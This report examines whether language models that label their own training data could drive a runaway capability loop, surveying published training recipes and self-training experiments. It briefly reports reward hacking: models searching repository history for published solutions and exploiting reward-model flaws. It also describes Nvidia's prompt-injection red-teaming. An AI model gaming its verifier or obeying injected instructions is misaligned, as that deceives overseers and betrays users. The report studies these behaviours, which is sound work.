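# Would a language model that labels its own data and runs its own training set off a capability feedback loop?

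## The training pipeline and what a feedback loop would require

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of examples, and is then trained further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Until recently, people made most of the judgements in that process. They wrote sample answers, compared replies, chose which documents to keep and decided which changes to the training code to adopt. Language models now do part of this work. Some researchers expect this to create a feedback loop, in which each model is better than the last at training its successor. Others expect it to save a lot of labour, but think the improvement in models will level off.

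The idea of a capability feedback loop is older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the early 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement". The phrase now usually means something closer to an automated research department. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, November 2026) applies it to the full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D), with no human intervention. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is, which is a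 fair question because making a model involves data, labels, code, experiments and chips, and a model can take over some of these while people keep the rest.

### From raw text to a finished model

A label is any judgement attached to training data that indicates what is right or better, such as a correct answer, a preference between two replies, a score, or a quality rating. Nearly every stage of training uses labels, but who or what supplies them varies.

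The training pipeline starts with collecting text. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, the company's engineers gathered web pages, public code, books and papers, removed duplicates and boilerplate such as menus, and sorted the rest by topic, quality and educational value. Each of those ratings is a label. Hand-written rules and small classifiers, which take little compute, supply most of the labels. Prompted language models handle more ambiguous cases, and people label the samples that the classifiers and model judges learn from. A language model's labels can also train a classifier. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Llama model rated pages for educational value for a web dataset called FineWeb-Edu, and a classifier learned from those ratings to score documents in bulk. A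 large model's ratings can therefore influence the selection of far more documents than the model rated itself.

Pretraining comes next. The model reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The only judgement involved is in choosing the documents and their proportions. Pretraining takes most of the calendar time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model released with all its data and code, reports about 47 days for pretraining and two short follow-up stages on more selective text, compared with about nine days for everything afterwards.

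Those nine days are post-training, which shapes behaviour and skill. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what went into a model's training data, defines this as further next-token prediction on pairs of prompt and response. The response is the label, since the model learns to imitate it. A person can write the response, or a stronger model can, which researchers call distillation. The model can also make many attempts itself and keep only those that pass some check, a method called rejection sampling. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a Chinese model family, describes large-scale rejection sampling for chat, reasoning, code and office work.

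Many requests have no single correct response, but people can still say which of two replies they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and then scores the main model's replies during training. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the preferred and rejected replies. A reward model applies a limited set of human judgements to many new replies, but it also carries over the gaps in those judgements. Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on the preferences of human annotators. In an internal audit, 87.8% of the replies that broke the company's safety policy still received at least three points out of five, so the engineers put a separate safety judge in front of the reward model.

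When an answer can be checked, developers can use reinforcement learning against a verifier. The model attempts the same problem many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. At Microsoft AI, an algebra program compares mathematical answers with reference answers, test suites check contest code, and a model judges answers where neither method works. For software repair, the company starts from real fixes in public code repositories. It runs each project's tests before and after the fix, and the tests that go from failing to passing become the verifier. Language-model agents built the sandboxes where this runs. Of about 4.87 million candidate fixes, 265,617 passed every check.

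Machines apply the labels in that pipeline, but much of what the model learns from the verifier began as human work. Programmers wrote the original fixes and most of the tests, and textbook authors wrote many of the reference answers. Models can also exploit the verifier. For example, some of Microsoft's models searched a repository's history for the published solution until the engineers removed it.

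Developers use evaluation to decide which version of a model goes forward. They measure how well it predicts text it has not seen, run it on benchmarks with known answers, and ask people to compare its replies with a rival model's. These labels never reach the model directly, but developers use them to guide every choice about data and code, and they can mislead. Microsoft AI prepared two data mixtures, one heavy in code and one heavy in science, and trained a fairly large model on each for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture had done better in small-scale tests, and early in the large run it also gave better predictions of unseen scientific text. The code-heavy mixture overtook it around the middle of training. The team suspects the cause was two science sources with little variety, which helped a small model but were less useful to a large one. A data quality rating may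 therefore be right for one model and wrong for its successor, and sometimes only an expensive training run will reveal the error.

The pipeline also depends on code and chips. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 chips generated attempts and only 768 updated the model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that generating synthetic data and screening prompts for that model family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report roughly 1.4 million for the main training of the larger Olmo 3 model. The chips differ, so the hours are not directly comparable, but producing data with models clearly takes a lot of computation in place of paid human work.

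### Saving labour, improving data, improving methods

Discussions of self-labelling often run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

Models can save money and time by labelling data, and for this their labels need only be about as good as the ones people would have given. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with staff from leading AI companies and outside experts, describes an employee who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone. The anecdote doesn't show whether the next model was any better as a result.

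The data loop is a stronger claim, namely that a model's labels make its successor better and the successor then produces better labels. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement similarly, as a process that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the one before. Their definition is rather broad because it allows outside help from verifiers and even from teacher models, and a student that copies a stronger teacher may stop improving when it catches up.

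A model can produce training data for its successor without making the successor much more capable. Engineers at Microsoft AI collected worked solutions that their model had produced during reinforcement learning, trained a fresh base model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. About a million solutions were enough for the new model to match the old one. Transferring earlier progress this way is useful, especially after a failed run, but further progress had to come from the resumed training and its verifier.

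In the research loop, models improve the methods, code and experiments that produce the next model. This loop can run without models labelling any data. An agent that finds a faster way to run the chips helps produce the next model even if people labelled every example. Conversely, a company could have models do all its labelling while its staff invent the new methods. Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case of the research loop, where people have little or nothing left to do.

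### Loop gain

Whether either loop runs away or fades depends on its loop gain, the ratio of the next cycle's improvement to this cycle's.

Suppose a first round of self-labelling raises a model's score by 10 points and the loop gain is 0.5. The following rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. The total approaches 20 points and never passes it. In general, a first improvement *g* with a constant loop gain *r* below one adds up to

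*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

With a loop gain of 0.9, the same 10-point start leads to a large total gain, but one that can't exceed 100 points. At exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. At 1.2, each round adds more than the last, and the total reaches about 260 points after ten rounds.

Good gave a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would stay the same size or grow, which an explosion requires. If successive improvements were 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each machine would be better than the last, but the total improvement would never reach 20.

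A loop with a gain below one can still speed up progress by amplifying improvements that come from people and new chips. If those sources alone add 10 points per cycle, a loop gain of 0.5 raises the improvement per cycle towards 20, doubling the pace for as long as they keep contributing. An observed doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out without them.

Some cautions apply to the arithmetic. Real loop gains need not stay constant, and one that starts above one may fall as the easy improvements run out. The scale matters too: a benchmark that stops at 100% will show shrinking improvements near the top whatever the model is doing. And loop gain counts cycles, while the world experiences months. If each cycle takes less time than the last, even equal steps arrive faster and faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,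 treat the months needed to train each generation as one of two main obstacles to a runaway. (Their own threshold of one concerns a different quantity, the returns to research effort, which belongs to economic models of research.)

### Conditions for a loop that sustains itself

The labels have to carry new information. A pass-or-fail mark carries one bit on a problem that the model solves half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average on a problem it solves 99% of the time. Microsoft AI discards training problems that its model solves less than 10% or more than 80% of the time, since nearly uniform results give the model little to learn from. As the model improves, old problems become too easy and the loop needs a source of harder ones. Running a test on the model's code may provide information that the model didn't have. A model that grades its own work can add information only if it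 judges better than it writes, and any errors it misses pass into the next round of training. In the worst case, repeated training on model output leads to model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

A model that gets better at contest mathematics closes the feedback loop only if it also gets better at grading, setting problems or designing experiments. Skills transfer unevenly even between neighbouring subjects. Microsoft AI found that training its model on science and contest problems improved its software engineering and tool use, but training on those two tasks neither helped nor hurt its performance on single-answer science problems. This is only weak evidence about grading or research, but it is a reason to measure transfer rather than assume it.

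Finally, a feedback loop requires that no other input limit the pace of research. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest untouched. Research as a whole then goes about 3.6 times faster, and even if that 80% were instant, it would go only five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Toner and colleagues apply to one possible future, in which people stay closely involved because some tasks resist automation. In another, the "expanding pie", research keeps turning up new kinds of work that only people can do. Computing power may be the tighter constraint, since it took a very large experiment to discover that the science-heavy mixture was worse. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the loop might ease this constraint itself. Whether it would do so fast enough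 is an empirical question.

### What different evidence can settle

Published training recipes can show who or what supplied the labels, and therefore how much of the work models have taken over. They can show that the data loop improves models only if the developer also trained a comparison model without the machine's labels. Experiments that run several rounds of self-training come closest to measuring loop gain directly, at least for the data loop. Theory can help establish when a model's own labels could improve it at all, and what would prevent that improvement.

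For the research loop, tests that give an agent a training job show what it can do under controlled conditions. Toner and colleagues value such benchmarks as early signals, because agents are able to do a task before people adopt them for it, but point out that the benchmarks do not reflect real working conditions. Company records do reflect those conditions, but they arrive late and depend largely on what companies choose to release. Forecasts from growth models are only as good as their assumptions about the returns to research. Measured rates of progress would show an acceleration from any cause, including more chips and more staff, so working out how much each cause contributed would require other evidence.

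The same observation can also support opposite forecasts. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected a plateau could conclude from a growing list of automated tasks that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Participants who expected rapid acceleration could attribute a model's failure to operate a mouse and keyboard to a need for better software tools.

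## How much labelling models already do in published training recipes

In the most detailed open recipes of 2026, models write most of the worked answers for post-training, and models and programs do most of the grading. But many of the answers come from another company's model, so improving the model being trained doesn't improve the next round of labels. People now supply less of the routine judgement and more of the tasks and grading criteria, which AI companies pay heavily for.

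### From human preferences to AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically took tens of thousands of human comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful replies. The researchers instead wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

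The first stage starts with an assistant that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give it a request designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and it usually complies. They ask the same model to criticise its reply against one principle, then to rewrite the reply based on that criticism. They repeat this with principles drawn at random, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

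In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits a principle. Those choices train the reward model for reinforcement learning. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Constitutional AI automated only the harmlessness labels. Crowdworkers had written the harmful requests, and the reward model still learned what counts as helpful from human comparisons. Crowdworkers also judged the resulting assistant, preferring it to ones trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness. But the earlier annotators had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas the researchers told the new judges to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the gain may therefore come from a clearer standard rather than a better labeller.

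In a separate test on 438 pairs of replies, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless reply, especially if they reasoned step by step first. They did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Labelling skill therefore rose with general capability, as a data loop requires, but the test compared models of different sizes, not successive rounds of self-training.

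### The 98% figure

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that models generated more than 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half of them demonstrations and half ratings of replies.

Those 10,000 ratings had a disproportionate influence. Nvidia's engineers first asked a language model to choose the better of two replies. On the difficult chat questions in a benchmark for reward models, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A reward model trained on the human ratings was right 87% of the time, so the engineers switched to it. It then ranked most of the machine-written preference data, which totalled 300,000 examples in the final stage.

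Nvidia also described a "self-reinforcing flywheel effect" in training Nemotron-4. In the first round, Mistral's Mixtral model wrote the training data. Nvidia used that data to train an unfinished version of Nemotron-4, which outperformed Mixtral and wrote the data for the next version. The second round counts as a turn of the data loop because the new model trained on data written by its predecessor. But pretraining was still running in parallel, so each round also started from a stronger base model. Nvidia credits both the data and the stronger base models but gives no figure for either, so the loop gain is unknown.

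The last stage of training repeated one preference method three times. The score on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 61.7% to 78.2%, then to 79.9%, and then stayed there. The three passes appear to have shared one dataset, so the gains may have stopped because the model had learned all it could from that data, rather than because the loop gain is far below one.

### Who writes and who checks in 2026

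Two years later, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes in unusual detail where each kind of training example came from. Four kinds show the range of sources.

| Training data | Origin of the tasks | Writer of the answers | Means of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Public collections of real conversations | GLM-5 | Nvidia's own reward model |
| Software repair | Issues in public code repositories | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | Hand-written rules about the agent's conduct |
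| Code for graphics chips | Open-source libraries and Nvidia's interfaces | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Compilation, numerical tests and speed |
| Science | Existing problem sets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |

Every writer in the table is a model from a developer other than Nvidia. DeepSeek models wrote about 3.7 million mathematics answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote about 3.5 million solutions to programming contest problems. People wrote few of the answers, but they had written most of the underlying problems, code and conversations. Nvidia also used data vendors where public material ran out. Vendors helped prepare questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and one vendor, AfterQuery, supplied office assignments.

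A fixed reward model can become a worse judge as the model it grades improves. Nvidia observed that larger, more capable models increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller than the model it graded. Its engineers responded by building a new judge from Ultra.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia used one model, Google's Gemma 4, for nearly all the work of producing training text in twelve Indian languages. Gemma 4 translated English documents, scored each translation from 0 to 100, and rewrote and rescored anything below 75. Nvidia kept only the translations that passed. People reviewed samples to improve the prompts and checks. Nvidia warns that a model may favour its own translations. After training on a mixture that included this text, the new model gained between 5 and 10 percentage points on five Indian-language benchmarks.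 The mixture also included some natural text in those languages, and Nvidia did not separate the effects of the two.

Olmo 3, the fully open model from the previous section, was also trained on human requests paired with machine replies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused much of Olmo 3's post-training recipe, lists about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the supervised examples draw on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. Another 311,000 are reasoning problems with checkable answers. After the supervised and preference stages, Ettinger and colleagues train Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning.

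Developers differ in which steps they automate. Microsoft AI used only human preferences for its reward model, while *Autodata* (2026) has an agent build a dataset.

### Choosing what a model reads

Models now also help select pretraining text. The clearest example is FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. Yang and colleagues report that, compared with unfiltered text, this filtering raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. These gains are relative, so a 12% rise would take a score of 33 to about 37.

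Models can write useful pretraining text as well as choose it. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia's researchers had a Qwen model turn facts from Wikipedia into questions, then added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. In a similar experiment, adding legal material, much of it written or cleaned up by a Qwen model, raised the average score on a legal benchmark from 65% to 75%. Unlike most other figures in training reports, these results measure the effect of particular datasets, though the benchmarks test the skills that the new data targeted.

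The FineWeb-Edu result shows only that one round of model-guided selection helped, which does not yet amount to a loop. Filtering the same web pages again with Llama's fixed ratings would achieve nothing. For the gain to repeat, a model trained on the filtered text would have to rate pages better than Llama did, and its ratings would have to select text that improved the next model further.

### A model's own labels and borrowed ones

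A label made by a model can come from the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or a stronger teacher model built by someone else. An outside teacher creates no loop. If DeepSeek's model writes the answers used to train Nvidia's, improving Nvidia's model does not improve DeepSeek's, so the next batch of answers will be no better unless DeepSeek has improved its own model.

In *Constitutional AI*, a model labels its own replies by critiquing them. Self-rewarding models go further by grading their own replies and training on the grades. Nvidia has used earlier versions of its models in safety work. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its engineers attacked an early version of the model and collected the prompts that got past its safeguards. They later used Super to write malicious instructions hidden in documents, kept those that fooled a smaller Nemotron model, and trained a specialist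 version of Ultra to ignore them. A program checked whether the specialist had carried out the attacker's request.

A recipe can mix all three sources. After its main round of reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions of Ultra. The main model then attempted tasks in each field while the relevant specialist scored every token it produced. Where no specialist existed, an earlier snapshot of the main model did the scoring. Nvidia then trained some new specialists from the improved model and repeated the procedure once.

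Better students led to better teachers, as in a loop, but the training also drew on an outside model. The reasoning specialist learned partly from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions to science problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it improved from 85.0% to 88.5%, close to DeepSeek's 89.1%. Across six benchmarks, it finished within one point of DeepSeek on four and behind on one, roughly as expected of a student catching up with its teacher. On the sixth, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it improved from 84.5% to 92.5% and passed DeepSeek's 88.0%. The specialist had also gone through reinforcement learning, which may explain the lead.

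Nemotron 3.5 Super was trained on a trillion tokens to match the predictions of the larger Ultra base model. After further training, it scored higher than Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, while using about 4.6 times fewer parameters per token. A company's own large model can evidently help produce a smaller successor that takes less compute to run and is better at some tasks. To complete the loop, Super or a later model built from it would have to help improve the next large model.

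### What companies still pay people for

Mercor hires professionals to produce training data, and demand for their work has been rising quickly. It should be falling if models could supply every useful label. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report based on a leaked financial document, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $400 million, to its contractors.

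The best-paid work requires professional judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering lawyers that rate in October. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He was announcing a $750 million investment at a $20 billion valuation, so his argument deserves less weight than the revenue. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company now also wants Chinese developers as customers.

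凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, describes the people who do this work. One former journalist joined several hundred others in writing sample requests, an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Software can often be checked by running it, but no program can check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. With a rubric, a model can grade any number of attempts at the same task. The division of labour resembles that of *Constitutional AI*, except that professionals now write criteria for individual tasks, instead of a few researchers writing ten general principles. The work is also precarious, and the journalist's project stopped two days after she started.

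The other growing product is the reinforcement learning environment, a software setting with tasks for a model to attempt and a grader to score its attempts. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drew on information from 18 people in the business and reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. At those prices it makes sense to buy well-made tasks even if models could write passable ones, so high spending doesn't prove that people are needed to write them.

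Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars and projects that it will grow three to five times into 2026. The two figures cover slightly different things, and only the second is an estimate of actual spending. Even $1 billion would be small compared with OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion.

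Simple tagging of text and images has lost ground to building tasks, environments and verifiers. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data companies, describes this shift in demand. Buyers there pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a person used an application. Surge, an established labelling company with reported revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, has set up a unit to build environments, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). How many ordinary annotators have lost work is less clear. Scale AI, which earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024, is no longer the laboratories' common supplier, but that is not evidence of automation, because Meta has absorbed most of the company, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

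Paying a person doesn't guarantee a human label, either. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a buyer could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". 硅星人 reports claims that some suppliers pay experts to put their names to synthetic data. Developers have begun to run their own tests on the data they buy and to blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

Some direct evidence shows that expert work still adds something. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five separate training runs on the finished Nemotron model, each using one set of expert-built tasks. Software tasks raised its score on a test of code repair from 86.9% to 92.1%. Questions about documents improved its office work by 8 points, even though that training involved none of the office tools. Another set taught the model to look before acting, and the share of office tasks in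 which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74% to 41%. The experiment compared each trained model with the original, not with one trained on tasks that models had written, so it can't show that experts were necessary.

### Share of data and share of improvement

Nemotron-4's 98% figure covers only post-training, not the nine trillion tokens of pretraining, and it gives a routine machine-written dialogue the same weight as one of the human ratings behind the reward model. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the work models had taken over. The volume of text a model generates can also be much larger than the amount used in training. Nvidia generated 2.83 trillion tokens of Indian-language text for Nemotron 3.5 but set aside only 10 billion tokens of Super's training for text in those languages, including natural text.

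Few developers train a comparison model for each part of a recipe, because each comparison can require another large training run. Most published recipes therefore show how well the whole mixture worked but not how much each part contributed.

The leading closed laboratories publish much less about how they train their models. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, a conversation with Lambert (2026), Denain could only suggest what OpenAI and Anthropic might be measuring internally. This is a serious gap, because Nvidia's heavy use of outside teachers may be a poor guide to what those companies do. A developer behind the frontier can make rapid progress by copying a stronger model, but a developer at the frontier has none to copy, so its labels have to come from its own models, from programs or from people.

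## Experiments in which a model trains on its own labels

A developer with no stronger model to copy can have its own model supply the labels. Since 2024 researchers have tried this, mostly on small open models. The first round usually helps, and some models match models trained on human labels. Further rounds tend to add less, and in several experiments the model eventually got worse. The outcome seems to depend largely on what checks the labels.

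### Grading its own replies

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model stays fixed while the main model improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the reward model to improve too, so they used one model for both jobs. They made their first model, M1, by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading. Llama 2 had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

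Each round of self-training then works as follows:

1. A separate Llama model, which never changes, writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four replies to each request.
3. The same model grades every reply three times on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The best and worst replies form a preference pair, and direct preference optimisation on these pairs produces the next model.

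Training M1 on its own labels produced M2, and training M2 on its own labels produced M3. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.9% of the comparisons, M2 15.4% and M3 20.4%. The two self-labelled rounds therefore added 5.4 and 5.1 points, a loop gain (the second increase divided by the first) of about 0.93.

That figure is high, but it comes from a single ratio, and the second round used 75% more preference pairs than the first. Replies also more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and judges tend to rate longer replies more highly. However, the researchers favoured the later models in a small blind comparison of replies to 50 requests.

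The judge's accuracy matters more for a data loop. M1 ranked pairs of replies the same way people had 78.7% of the time, M2 80.4% and M3 81.7%. Judging improved even though neither round of self-training added grading examples, so some skill transferred from writing replies to assessing them. But the original grading examples had raised agreement with the human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, more than four times the improvement from both rounds combined.

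Win rates rose for most kinds of request but not for mathematics and logical reasoning. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge. They stopped at M3 and expected the effect to level off in practice.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta and its academic partners, attributes the rapid saturation of such methods to their failure to improve the model's judging. In this version, the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results. The win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same test rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Training the model's judging directly appears to help, though a language model's judgements still determine both the training labels and the test result.

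### Writing and repairing its own dataset

*Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LANCE, a system in which a model generates, cleans and reviews its own training examples as well as annotating them. Each round updates one dataset of sample replies and another of preferences. The model trains on the replies, then on the preferences, and the resulting model starts the next round.

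LANCE raised the average score of Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, by 3.64 points across several benchmarks. It raised the score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, by only 1.75 points. Part of the larger gain therefore probably came from doing ordinary post-training more cheaply.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains new training text based on the passage and sometimes settings for the training run. The model then trains on that text and takes a test. Reinforcement learning uses the test results to make the model more likely to write self-edits that lead to good scores.

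The main test used questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and the model had to answer without seeing the passage. Training on self-written text instead of the passages themselves raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. It also worked better than training on text written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI. Evidently, a weaker model can learn to write training text that suits it better than a stronger model's text does. The reward still depended on people, who wrote SQuAD's questions and answers. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each self-edit needs its own small training run before it can be rewarded.

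*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. Such code might collect data or rewrite the software around the model. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and a few settings. Removing that restriction would turn its data loop into a research loop.

### Setting its own problems, with a program as verifier

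Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems as well. One model both proposes problems and solves them. Each problem leaves out a short program, its input or its output, so the model must write a program that fits several examples, find an input that would produce the output, or predict the output. A Python interpreter runs the code to check each answer. The only example the researchers supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged.

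The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. The reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that solve the problem, except that it is zero when no attempt succeeds. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved every time earns zero. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. Each training step updates the same parameters for both proposing and solving, so the loop consists of many small cycles instead of a few large rounds.

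Larger models gained more. Averaged over coding and mathematics benchmarks, the coding versions of Qwen2.5 improved as follows:

| Model size | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. Most of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the method trained it only on code. On tests resembling the training problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. The method helped Llama 3.1 8B less, raising its score by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-collected problems.

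*LongZero* (2026), which extends this approach to reasoning over long documents, traces it to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017 without using any human games. Go suits self-play unusually well because the rules determine the winner however strong the players become, and each player improves at the same rate as its opponent. Winning is also the only aim, so a program that beats its predecessors has made the progress its developers wanted.

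Running a Python program checks a model's prediction as reliably as the rules of Go determine who won a game. But no rule determines which programs are worth predicting, and practice on invented puzzles is useful only if the skill carries over to other work. Go practice doesn't have to carry over, because the aim is only to play Go better. The mathematics results suggest that some of the skill from the puzzles does carry over, which a better score on the model's own puzzles would not have been enough to show.

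*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar division between proposer and solver to agents that search for information. These agents trained without curated questions and answers and matched or exceeded strong supervised baselines. The loop can therefore work on tasks other than coding when the model has a source of facts beyond its own parameters.

### Setting its own problems, with a majority vote as verifier

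Many problems have definite answers that no program can easily check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the model's most common answer as the label. It trained two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets the most reward when half of the Solver's attempts at a problem agree on its most common answer, and it loses reward for repetitive questions.

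In each round, the Challenger trains and then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each question ten times. The researchers keep a question only if its most common answer appears three to seven times, and the Solver then trains to give that answer.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 48.1 after the first round, 48.4 after the second and 49.1 after the third, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. The first round produced more than four-fifths of the gain up to the third. An 8-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern over three rounds. From the first round to the second, the loop gain was about 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger.

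R-Zero was still a surprisingly good source of labels. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems instead, its mathematics average was less than one point higher than with R-Zero. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human labels raised the average 2.35 points above training on the human labels alone. R-Zero could reasonably serve as a cheap preparatory stage, even though its gains do not continue.

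The labels deteriorated quickly. Judged against a Gemini model's answers, the majority vote was right on 71% of the questions in the first round and only 42% in the fourth. This design makes the decline hard to avoid because the Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which the Solver's answers are split, and the majority answer is least reliable on those questions. In *Absolute Zero*, the labels come from running Python, which is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, so harder problems do not make the labels worse.

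Bad labels only partly explain why the models decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also causes a form of model collapse. When they used a single model as both Challenger and Solver, its score peaked after one round and then fell steadily.

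Later systems have run more cycles. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternates five steps of Challenger training with ten steps of Solver training for about ten rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever new questions arrive and then recovers, so the Challenger is still finding harder questions late in the run. Because the questions keep changing, this accuracy doesn't measure how much the Solver has improved overall. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves with the Challenger and Solver.

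All of these models are much smaller than leading commercial models. The largest is Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and most of the later experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models did better in both *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero*, so results from small models may understate what a frontier developer could achieve.

### When the model learns to agree with itself

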